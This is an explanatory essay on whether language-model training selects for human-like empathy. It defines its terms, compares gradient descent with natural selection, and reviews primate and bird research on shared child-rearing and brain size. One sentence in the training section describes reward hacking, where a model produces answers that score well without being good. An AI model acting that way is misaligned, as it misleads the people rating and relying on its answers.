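# Does learning to predict human text select for anything like human empathy?

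## What do "empathy", "theory of mind" and "select for" mean?

Empathy is a family of abilities and feelings through which people understand and respond to one another's minds. Evolutionary theorists have traced it to the way human ancestors raised their children, to life in complicated groups and to the value of a good reputation. Developers train large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first to predict human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. The models write fluently about grief and embarrassment, and their replies to users often read as kind. People disagree about whether such training favours anything like human empathy, or only the ability to write as an empathic person would. Part of that disagreement is about words, because "empathy" has several meanings and "select for" has at least two.

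### Four things in one scene

Suppose Mara and Tom share an office, and Mara has just read that her contract will end in the spring. When Tom comes in, she smiles, says her weekend was lovely and asks about his. Tom notices that her smile is a little too fixed and that she shut her laptop when she saw him.

Tom may work out that Mara has had bad news and would rather he didn't know. He may feel his own mood drop. He may want things to go well for her. He may also help, for example by taking over her afternoon meeting. In everyday life these four responses tend to occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

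Working it out takes **theory of mind**, the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or feels. *At the heart of human communication* traces the term to work by Premack and Woodruff. Competing terms include "mindreading", "folk psychology" and "cognitive empathy". The definition doesn't require Tom to feel anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes someone who knows that a woman has a diagnosis of depression, knows what depression is like, and infers that she is sad. That inference counts as theory of mind, so a system that got such answers right from general knowledge alone would qualify too.

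The drop in Tom's mood is **affective empathy**, which means having a feeling because someone else has it, as when you wince at someone's injury. Its most basic form is emotional contagion, in which people catch a mood without knowing where it came from. A newborn who cries on hearing another newborn cry is probably an example. Many researchers would call Tom's reaction "empathy" only if he is aware that his sadness comes from attending to Mara and is not about his own life.

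**Caring** is being motivated by another's welfare for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Tom cares about Mara if he wants things to go well for her, for her sake. Psychologists call this empathic concern, but the social psychologist Dan Batson separates the emotion from the motive in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009). He uses "empathic concern" for an emotion felt for someone in need, and "altruism" for a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. After 35 years of experiments, he hypothesizes that the emotion produces the motive. He also distinguishes feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* they feel, since one can be concerned for an unconscious accident victim, who presumably feels nothing.

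Taking over the meeting is **prosocial behaviour**, which is behaviour that benefits another, whatever the motive. Tom might do it because the manager is watching, or because Mara's gloom is spoiling his morning and he wants it to stop. In the second case he feels what psychologists call personal distress, which is triggered by another's trouble but is about oneself. In the discussion the National Humanities Center published below Batson's essay, the psychologist Eric Stocks points out that this distress can lead people to help when they have no easier way to get rid of it.

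Caring can even reduce helping, so counting helpful acts can make people who care more appear to care less. Batson describes a study by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help brought a short-term benefit but, for half of the participants, also risked long-term harm to the recipient. When help carried that risk, participants whom the experimenters had led to feel empathic concern helped less than the others.

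### Why one word covers three of them

People routinely use "empathy" to mean theory of mind, affective empathy or caring, partly because of the word's history. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into", a term from the theory of art. Before that, people mostly said "sympathy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, current research grew out of two traditions. Philosophers and psychologists studying how people can know other minds treated empathy as a kind of knowledge, while those who followed David Hume and Adam Smith in studying what makes people moral treated it as a kind of feeling. Some definitions became very loose. One from 1969 counted any emotional reaction to another's emotion as empathy, including envy and delight at someone's misfortune.

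Batson has distinguished eight uses of the word "empathy". *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire* treats two of them as common: knowing another person's inner state, and feeling the same emotion as that person. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, includes both in one definition, the ability and tendency to share and understand other people's inner states.

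In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) sought definitions that most of a panel of 45 researchers from several disciplines could accept. About 82% agreed to limit "empathy" to experiencing another's feelings while keeping them distinct from one's own, and 85% agreed to replace "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", meaning the attribution of mental states. They also proposed narrowing "theory of mind" to mentalizing that relies on everyday knowledge of how minds work. But 66% of the panel had been using "theory of mind" and "mentalizing" as strict synonyms, and this broader sense of "theory of mind" is still the usual one.

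The evidence needed to show that a language model has empathy depends on what "empathy" means. If it means theory of mind, tests with right and wrong answers can largely settle the question. If it means affective empathy, someone has to explain what it would mean for a model to have a feeling, or a state that functions like one. If it means caring, correct answers about other people's feelings prove very little, because a skilled negotiator also works out what the other person is feeling, but does so to gain an advantage over them.

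### The false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind in children is the false-belief task, in which a child must predict what someone with a false belief will do. In the best-known version, the child watches Sally hide an object and leave. While Sally is away, Anne hides it somewhere else. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who points to the original hiding place, despite knowing the object has moved, seems to understand that people can have false beliefs. Three-year-olds fail consistently, across hundreds of replications according to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, and on the standard view children master the task at around four.

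It is less clear what passing or failing the task proves. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, discuss the finding that once children start to pass the false-belief task, they begin to fail control versions in which the character's belief is true. Four-year-olds may be using a shortcut, assuming that people who saw what happened will act successfully and people who didn't will act unsuccessfully, without thinking about beliefs at all. Or they may understand beliefs but be confused by the control version because its question seems strange. Younger children's failures are also hard to interpret, because they may stem from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside what one knows oneself. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* found that younger children were just as likely to pass as older ones in a version of the task without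 that difficulty.

None of these versions measures whether the child minds that Sally is about to be disappointed.

### Selection in evolution

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring can inherit the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others in a struggle for existence. In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more long-legged young, so long legs spread over many generations.

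Biologists often define evolution as the resulting change in gene frequencies, and the arithmetic is simple. Let $p$ be the share of a population with some heritable variant and $s$ its reproductive advantage. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the standard formula for the change in one generation:

$$\Delta p = \frac{sp(1-p)}{1+sp}$$

If a variant has a 5% advantage, it rises from 1% of the population to about 1.05% in one generation, or from 50% to about 51.2%. These small gains add up, taking the variant from 1% to 99% in roughly 190 generations.

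Claims about the evolution of empathy have this form. For example, Hrdy and Burkart (2020) propose in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* that selection favoured infants who were good at reading and appealing to their carers. They mean that such infants survived more often, so their descendants made up a growing share of later populations.

### Selection in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Training changes the weights so as to reduce a measure of error, the loss. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight $x_i$, the training program computes how much the loss $U$ would change if that weight went up slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

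$$x_i \rightarrow x_i - \alpha \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over and over with fresh examples.

"Selection" is more than a figure of speech here, even though there is only one network and it has no offspring. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) compared gradient descent with training a single network by blind mutation. Each step of blind mutation adds a small random number to every weight and checks the loss. If the loss has not risen, the mutation stays. If it has risen by $\Delta U$, the mutation stays only with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. They proved that, in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, the average path of the weights is exactly that of gradient descent with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$,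 where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation. The proof covers only the simplest mutation scheme, and the match is not exact for larger mutations, though it still appeared in simulations.

Arthur argues from biology that selection doesn't require a population. Three conditions are enough for what he calls cumulative selection: a system varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state stays close enough to the last for gains to build up. Evolution by natural selection is then a special case. His example is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Trying one random combination per second, someone would need about $10^{25}$ years to hit a given phrase, but they could do it in about ten minutes with the same single lock if they kept each correct letter and spun only the other wheels.

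Arthur counts neural networks among his examples. The fit is imperfect, because his first condition is random variation and gradient descent computes each step rather than finding it by chance. But the analogy is good enough here. "Training selects for a trait" means that weights which produce the trait get a lower loss because of it, so training moves the network towards them.

Language models are trained in two main stages. In **pre-training**, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of mostly human writing, and the loss depends on how much probability it gave to the piece that came next. In **post-training**, developers shape the pre-trained model into an assistant, using example answers, ratings and rewards. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) outlines the classic method. People compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns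 to predict which answers people prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Some later methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. A known weakness of the classic method is "reward hacking", in which the model finds answers that score well without being good. The two stages exert different selection pressures, so raters may still favour a trait that doesn't improve prediction.

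### Selected for, or carried along

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. An animal has both traits or neither, so when hearts spread through a population, the noise spreads too. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), the philosopher of biology Sober uses this case to distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There was selection *of* both traits, because animals with either one did better on average, but there was selection *for* pumping blood only, because pumping caused them to do better and the noise was a by-product. Sober's *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) gives a simpler example, a toy that sifts objects through round holes. If all the round objects happen to be red, only red ones fall through, but they do so because they are round.

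By-products are common in biology. A gene may spread because it has one useful effect, and carry a useless effect along with it. A useless gene may also spread because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini reject this distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argue that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one natural selection favours, because selection has no mind to distinguish them. Sober replies that no mind is needed, because "selection for" is a claim about causes, which biologists can test as they test other such claims, by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could muffle an animal's heart but let it pump, then stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see how the animal fares in each case. This seems right, and the test also applies to neural networks, at least in principle.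 Researchers could remove whatever produces a trait, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the loss goes up.

Much of the dispute about empathy, in humans as well as machines, is about this distinction. Batson suspects that human concern for strangers is an extension of parental care, which evolved because children die without it. He and his colleagues had female undergraduates read about "Kayla", who was recovering from a badly broken leg and was described as a fellow student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the readers' concern averaged 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. They had rated the student as most like themselves, so similarity to themselves did not explain their concern. Batson attributes it to similarity to one's offspring. This explanation fits the child well but the animals less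 well, because the puppy scored below the adult dog.

The primatologist Frans de Waal, replying to Batson, liked the parental account but thought it incomplete. He argued that if people extend parental feeling to unrelated adults at some disadvantage to themselves, a survival advantage must keep the habit going. Batson answered that the habit could persist as long as selection against it wasn't strong. On his view, caring for unrelated adults may just have come along with caring for children, whereas de Waal's view implies that selection favoured it in its own right.

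A trait that arose as a by-product is still real. If Tom's concern for Mara is left over from parental instinct, he is still concerned for her. A history of selection also doesn't make a motive selfish. Parental care spread because it helped parents pass on their genes, but parents want their children to be well.

Learning complicates the comparison further. *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018) presents evidence from animals, infants, adults and robots that people learn emotional contagion through social interaction in childhood, rather than inheriting it ready-made. If so, evolution may have selected for infants who learn readily from the people around them, and those infants then usually learn affective empathy. A language model also learns its abilities, but from a different kind of exposure to people.

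For both human evolution and language model training, we need evidence on three questions: whether the process selects for theory of mind, for affective empathy, and for caring.

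## Did shared child-rearing make humans caring?

Parental care is the oldest proposed origin of human caring. Batson and de Waal both start from the fact that mammals and birds cared for their young long before humans existed. Such care spreads because the young who are fed are likely to carry any gene that made their parents feed them.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton extended this reasoning to other relatives. According to **Hamilton's rule**, selection favours helping when

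$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up by helping, and $b$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. Relatedness, $r$, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper. It is 0.5 between full siblings or between parent and child, and 0.125 between first cousins.

Suppose that helping a relative leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the relative with five more. For a full sibling, $rb$ is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for helping siblings would spread. For a first cousin, $rb$ is 0.125 × 5 = 0.625, so a gene for helping cousins would die out. It would spread only if the cousin gained more than eight offspring.

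An animal that responds to any hungry infant nearby doesn't need to do this sum, or even know who its relatives are, as long as the infants nearby are usually kin. Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* describes a proposal by the ornithologists David Ligon and Brent Burt, called "misplaced parental care", for how this readiness to respond could extend beyond parents. Where chicks are helpless and slow to mature, selection makes parents very sensitive to their signals. If grown offspring have a reason to stay at home, such as a territory to inherit, they hear the chicks too and start feeding them.

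Kin selection could have helped establish shared care among human ancestors. Bell, Hinde and Newson (2013), in *Who Was Helping?*, modelled a population with three types of mother. Independent mothers raised their children without other mothers' help, cooperative mothers shared care with a partner, and opportunistic mothers accepted help without returning it. Cooperative mothers did well under a wide range of conditions, mainly because sharing let them have children at shorter intervals. Kin selection in the model made cooperative mothers more likely to find each other, and a little of it could be enough for them to spread however rare they were. But no study had measured how shared care affects a child's chance of reaching adulthood, so the modellers had to try values ranging from serious harm to large benefit.

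### Hrdy's hypothesis

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that shared child-rearing changed human minds before humans had very large brains or language. Humans practise **cooperative breeding**, in which individuals other than the parents regularly help to raise the young. Among other primates, only marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys called callitrichids, do so extensively. CARTA's *Cooperative Breeding* notes that no other ape shares its newborns or lets others feed them.

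Her argument begins with human ancestors, whose children had ever larger brains, matured slowly and needed food from adults for years after weaning. Apes with such dependent young breed slowly. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if mothers raised their young alone, a population with brains larger than about 665 cubic centimetres would die out. Female gorillas have brains of about 434 cubic centimetres, and women have brains of about 1,213.

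Mothers therefore needed help from fathers, grandmothers, older children and others. With help they could wean earlier and conceive again sooner. Hrdy and Burkart think mothers were getting this help by about two million years ago, in *Homo erectus*. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera report in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2017) that in present-day societies, people other than the mother provide about half of childcare after early infancy. Because mothers relied on helpers, their own commitment also became less certain. Great ape mothers may carry a dead infant for days, whereas human mothers in many traditional societies have sometimes abandoned newborns when conditions were bad.

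When child-rearing was shared, a human baby had to keep its mother's interest and also win over other people, who might be busy, tired or fonder of another child. A baby chimpanzee, in constant contact with its mother, has little need to attract anyone's attention. Human infants learned which smiles and sounds brought food and attention. Over many generations, selection favoured the infants who were best at reading and charming their carers.

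Shared care also changed the carers. When mothers let others hold their babies, the contact set off some of the same hormonal changes in the helpers that mothers undergo. Hrdy and Burkart cite evidence that a few hours with a grandchild raises grandparents' levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in nursing and bonding. In marmosets, oxytocin rises in the whole group after a birth. Carers who responded this way would have kept more of their young relatives alive.

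The pressure on infants would select for theory of mind, because a baby benefits from recognising when an aunt is in the mood to share and working out what pleases her. Caring about her doesn't bring the same benefit, since a charming baby gets fed whether or not it cares how she is doing. Carers, however, would be selected for caring, because one who wants the child to be well will go on feeding it when it isn't begging. This takes little theory of mind, as hunger is not hard to recognise. Every carer was once an infant, so Hrdy's hypothesis can account for both traits in one species.

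Marmosets suggest that animals can care for others without a theory of mind. They share food and carry one another's babies, but researchers haven't detected a theory of mind in them. A marmoset follows another's gaze, for instance, but doesn't register what the other one sees. Hrdy and Burkart think humans differ because the apes that took up shared care already had a rudimentary theory of mind, which then developed under the new conditions. They acknowledge that this is speculative, since nobody can observe those apes' infants.

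### The group service experiment

If the part of the hypothesis about carers is right, species that share more of their infant care should be more willing to give, which researchers can test on living animals. *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, apes and three groups of Swiss kindergarten children. The study focused on unprompted giving, which it calls proactive prosociality. Help in response to signs of need is a separate matter, because other great apes may offer it too.

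A board sat on sloping rails outside the animals' enclosure, with a handle at one end and a food bowl at the other. An animal could pull the board within reach by the handle, but the board slid away as soon as the animal let go. The bowl was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so the animal that pulled could never get the food itself and had to keep holding the board while another member of the group ate.

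The animals first learned to use the board to feed themselves. Each group then had five test sessions, with 70 chances to give in each, alternating with five control sessions in which the bowl was empty. The researchers scored only the last two test sessions, when the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling got them nothing. The score was the percentage of trials in which one animal provided food for another, counting only givers that pulled significantly more often when the bowl held food than when it was empty. For groups that kept giving, the researchers added a phase in which mesh blocked the food, to see whether pulling declined when nobody could eat.

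Lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs provided no food in the last two sessions, while the lion tamarins provided food in 98.6% of trials in their last session. The best predictor of a species' score was its amount of allomaternal care, meaning care by anyone other than the mother. The researchers compared this with other explanations, including brain size, tolerance around food, cooperative hunting and strong pair bonds. Among the nonhuman species, the next-best predictor, pair bonds, was 16 points behind on a standard measure of how well a model fits the data. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 10 points as strong evidence against the worse model. The children's score was also close to the score predicted from the other species.

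The comparison included brain size because some researchers had suggested that unprompted giving depends on cognitive abilities, especially theory of mind. Taken alone, brain size was weakly related to giving, and species with larger brains tended to give less. Brain size is a crude stand-in for theory of mind, but the result does not support the idea that cleverer primates are more generous.

### What marmosets are trying to do

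Burkart and van Schaik (2020), in *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, looked for signs that marmosets pull a handle in order to get food to each other, rather than just out of habit or excitement.

They first varied whether anyone could receive the food. The marmosets pulled in 16% of trials when the compartment by the food bowl was empty and in 56% when it held half the group, even though fewer animals were then left near the handle. The researchers then timed 231 successful deliveries in another group. In 79% of them, the giver let go of the board in the same second that the recipient took the food.

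The researchers also re-examined recordings of a game in which one marmoset could give food to another. When the recipient ignored the food, givers tended to look at or for their partner more, although the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. The reaction was stronger in marmosets that had been more generous towards that partner.

Marmosets don't seem to share food to look good. Burkart and van Schaik cite an experiment in which marmosets shared more food with infants when no other adults were present, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to impress others.

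Each of the new tests used a single group, and the trials with an empty compartment always came first, so the marmosets may have pulled more in the later trials for some other reason. Together, the results still make it likely that a marmoset at the handle wants its companion to take the food. It is harder to establish whether it wants this for the companion's sake, because it may simply enjoy feeding others, as some people enjoy feeding ducks.

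Cooperative breeders are not uniformly generous either. Cronin, Schroeder and Snowdon (2010), in *Prosocial behaviour emerges independent of reciprocity in cottontop tamarins*, noted that earlier tests of such species had produced mixed results. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, found that marmoset groups with more female helpers gave less. She links this to female helpers' more ambivalent role in raising infants.

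### Crows, magpies and macaques

Apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the 2014 comparison were callitrichids. They may have inherited their generosity from a common ancestor that was generous for some unrelated reason, in which case the several species count as little more than one piece of evidence. Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016) raised this problem in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* and tested a member of the corvids, the bird family that includes crows and jays. They replaced the sliding board with a seesaw. A bird that landed on a perch brought food within reach of the others but couldn't reach it itself.

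Azure-winged magpies, which breed cooperatively, delivered food in 98% of the final trials in one group and 96% in the other. The giver nearly always landed before any other bird was waiting for food. The study included only nine magpies, however, and four of them hardly ever landed on the perch.

Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) extended the test to eight species in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*. The percentages below count only food provided by birds that landed significantly more often in the real test than in both control conditions, which is why one magpie group scores lower here.

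| Species | Cooperative breeder? | Nests in colonies? | Food provided, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Yes | 98%, 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | No | 57% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Yes | 33% |
| Rook | No | Yes | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | No | 70%, 0% |
| Common raven | No | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | No | 16% |
| Siberian jay | No | No | 0%, 0% |

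Birds from cooperatively breeding species gave more overall, but this effect came from females. Among males, those from colony-nesting species gave more, perhaps because living at close quarters favours tolerance. The link with cooperative breeding also weakened when the researchers left out either the large-billed crows or the jackdaws. The sample included only two cooperative breeders, so the study offers modest support for Hrdy's view. It also suggests that giving can arise without helpers at the nest.

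Japanese macaques are a bigger problem for this idea. They have a strict hierarchy and don't breed cooperatively, and tests on captive groups had found 0% giving. Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues (2023), in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, gave the same kind of test to a semi-free group of more than 170. Twenty-five took part, and nine that appeared to understand the task provided food in 68.8% of trials. They gave more to kin, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and to animals with which they had tolerant relationships.

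A swing from 0% to nearly 69% within one species is as large as many of the differences between species in the 2014 comparison. The two groups of New Caledonian crows differed just as much. The 2014 comparison tested most species in only one group. The correlation with shared care may well be real, but it depends on scores that could change a good deal with another group or setting.

Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026), in *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, treat shared infant care as one of several ways animals come to depend on each other. They gave macaques a task in which two animals had to pull both ends of a string at the same time. Species with stricter hierarchies succeeded more often, but with fewer partners. In the most despotic societies, 32% of possible pairs ever cooperated, compared with 89% in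 the most egalitarian. Their explanation is that animals help those they depend on, so cooperative breeders, which depend on the whole group, help more widely than animals that depend on a few allies. If so, shared care may have led human ancestors, who already helped their friends and relatives, to help a wider circle.

*Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that bonobos gave very little in the group service test, as Hrdy's hypothesis predicts for a species without shared care. But the paper also notes that the hypothesis doesn't explain why bonobos and chimpanzees help others who show signs of need.

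### The dispute over parental mechanisms

Thornton and McAuliffe (2015), in *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?*, reviewed the behaviour and abilities of cooperative breeders and found no compelling evidence that raising young together requires special mental abilities. Social learning, teaching and coordination also occur in species that don't share the care of their young, and may not be very mentally demanding.

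Burkart and van Schaik replied in 2016. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, quote them as agreeing that there is little evidence that shared care poses distinct cognitive challenges. In their revised claim, they argued that shared care requires animals to be motivated to tolerate one another and to give without being asked. These motives may, as a side effect, help the animals do better in social tasks and, under some conditions, may eventually allow larger brains to evolve.

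Thornton and colleagues did not accept this version either. They saw no reason why helpers should need new motives, because parents already respond to begging and have hormones that prepare them for care. They also objected to measuring *allomaternal* care, which includes care by fathers and so is common in species with no other helpers. They doubted that generosity in captivity reflects behavior in the wild, where callitrichids give food almost entirely to young animals, mostly by letting them take it.

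This last point is fair about giving between adults, but adults do offer food to the young unprompted. Hrdy and Burkart describe adult golden lion tamarins in Brazil that catch prey and call the young over to take it from their hands. Near the end of weaning, helpers may supply up to 90% of a youngster's diet.

The argument about parental mechanisms weakens a claim about caring less than it might appear to. If helpers feed other animals' young because the young trigger a parental response in them, then shared care has extended parental caring to more recipients, which is roughly what Hrdy needs. In their 2025 restatement of the case, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues similarly argue that cooperation outside child-rearing uses the hormonal system for infant care, particularly oxytocin. Once that system responds in all of a group's adults, not just mothers, general cooperativeness can easily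 follow. On this account, as on Batson's, kindness to other adults may have begun as a by-product of care for the young.

The case that shared child-rearing led to theory of mind is weaker. The 2025 paper still holds that infants came under selection for social skills because they had to win care from several people. But marmoset infants also have to win care from several adults, and marmosets show no detectable theory of mind. So shared care can't be enough on its own, and the explanation has to include abilities that apes already had.

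Thornton and colleagues had also asked why energy saved by helpers should go into bigger brains rather than more offspring, as it seems to have done in callitrichids. In the restated case, shared care provided the energy that large brains needed, and the evidence cited is fossil teeth suggesting that shared care came first. This addresses the timing and the energy supply, but not what human ancestors gained from being cleverer.

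### Tomasello's alternative

The psychologist Michael Tomasello looks for that gain in adult life. He and his colleagues proposed in 2012 that human cooperation began when early humans came to depend on finding food together, a process that started around two million years ago. Someone who can't get food without a partner has a stake in that partner's survival, so helping can benefit the helper even when the two are unrelated. This reasoning resembles Hamilton's rule, with dependence in place of kinship.

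Tomasello's group accepted that shared care might explain why humans are less aggressive than other apes and more tolerant around food. But they doubted that attracting a carer's attention is a hard enough problem to lead to language, social norms and institutions. They thought a better candidate was the problem of coordinating a joint effort, in which each partner has a role and has to follow what the other intends.

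Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera acknowledge that the foraging account also has a difficulty. If sharing attention evolved for foraging, it is odd that babies start doing it with adults at around nine months, many years before they can help on a hunt. They therefore combine the two hypotheses. Skills that first helped infants win care lasted into adulthood, where they also helped people work together. Skills that first helped adults forage appeared earlier and earlier in childhood, because they were useful then too and because children had longer to practise them. Shared child-rearing and joint foraging also supported each other, since a mother with helpers could gather more food and share it with them.

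In this combined account, the pressure to get on with others continued into adulthood. Adults could choose whom to forage with, and those who kept too much of the food for themselves risked having no partner next time.

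## What did group life and reputation select for?

A foraging partner can also be a competitor for mates, rank or food. Monkeys and apes live among such allies and rivals, and since the 1970s many researchers have argued that coping with them made primates clever.

### Outwitting one's companions

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes can solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories when they seem to have little use for this ability in the wild. The gorillas he watched for two months had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use trial and error or copy one another to learn even the seemingly inventive skill of fishing for termites with sticks.

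Humphrey argued that the hard problems come from other animals, which, unlike fruit, can respond to what a monkey does. A social primate has to predict what others will do, how they will react to its own moves and what it stands to gain or lose, using evidence that is ambiguous and soon out of date. Humphrey compared this to chess. He also expected the process to reinforce itself, because if any heritable trait that helped an animal outwit its companions spread, later generations would face cleverer companions.

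In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this idea into the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. They were especially interested in tactical deception, such as when a young baboon screams as if under attack so that its mother chases another adult away from food. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) compared field reports of deception across the primates, adjusting for observation time. Primates with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is heavily involved in reasoning, deceived more often. However, deception doesn't prove theory of mind, because an animal can learn that a trick works without understanding what its victim believes.

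The anthropologist Robin Dunbar gave more weight to cooperation. According to his **social brain hypothesis**, primates live in groups largely for protection against predators, and they need large brains to hold the groups together. In *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* (Dunbar, 1993), he notes that animals in larger groups suffer more harassment. They protect themselves by forming small coalitions whose members groom and help one another, so each animal has to keep track of its own allies and of who supports whom.

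In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) argue that the Machiavellian version can't explain why animals would stay in a group that exploits them. Grazing herd animals have plenty of opportunities to exploit each other, yet they have neither Machiavellian habits nor large brains. Primate groups also need restraint. If some members want to rest while others are still hungry, one side has to give way or the group drifts apart.

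On either version, theory of mind would be useful, but an animal could use it to harm others as easily as to help them. Being able to tell what a companion wants makes it easier to support that companion in a fight, and also to rob it.

### Group size and the neocortex

Dunbar tested his hypothesis with the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Across 36 genera of primates, it accounted for 76% of the variation in average group size. The best-fitting line was

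$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389\,\log_{10} C$$

where $N$ is the average group size and $C$ is the neocortex ratio. A genus with twice the ratio of another would be expected to live in groups about ten times as large. Dunbar (1998), in *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, also tried ecological explanations. Neocortex size did not correlate with the amount of fruit in the diet, the size of the animals' range or how hard their food was to extract.

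The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a predicted group size of 148 people. This is the source of "Dunbar's number", the popular claim that people can maintain about 150 relationships. The human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Dunbar gave a 95% range of 100 to 231. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the analysis with more data and newer methods, got ranges as wide as 4 to 520, and concluded that no single number is worth stating. The social brain hypothesis could still be right even if nobody can calculate a natural group size for humans.

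### The challenge from diet

The correlation among other primates has also been challenged. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) used more than 140 species, whereas most earlier studies used fewer than 50. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests two reasons. Fruit is concentrated in certain places and at certain times and often has a protective skin, so eating it may take more thought. It also supplies more energy, which a large brain needs.

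Later work again linked sociality to brain size, though not quite as Dunbar proposed. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) analysed 128 species with a model that allows for the time species take to adapt when their way of life changes. Leaf-eating species tended to have smaller brains, and species with more complex social systems tended to have larger ones. Together, diet, mating system and group size explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. But group size itself had a slight negative effect, which seemed to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives.

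Such results depend heavily on how researchers set up the analysis. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested the same predictors in different combinations. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as strong as the observed one if there were really no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Across these combinations, the p-value for the number of males in a group ranged from 0.039 to 0.780, while the p-value for the number of females stayed between 0.0003 and 0.015.

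Dunbar and Shultz reply in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023) that many of these studies address the wrong question. Suppose predation selects for larger groups, larger groups select for larger brains, and larger brains need richer food. Diet would then correlate closely with brain size without being the reason large brains evolved. Similarly, cars with larger engines use more fuel, but people don't buy large engines in order to use more fuel. Dunbar (2026) repeats this objection in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, in response to two studies that found no link between brain size and group size.

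The two sides also tend to measure different things. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* and found that sociality was consistently associated with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to body size.

The reply is a fair warning about statistics, but it doesn't establish that group size was the cause. Nearly all the evidence is correlations between living species, which fit several causal explanations. Diet clearly matters, either as a pressure or as a limit, and some kind of social complexity probably does too. The evidence for a simple effect of group size is weaker than it looked in the 1990s.

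Brain size is an indirect measure of theory of mind. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, directly tested 96 lemurs from six species. In the social task, a lemur could take food from a person who was facing it or from one who was facing away. Species that live in larger groups did better at this task, which involves a skill useful for stealing, but not at a non-social test of self-control.

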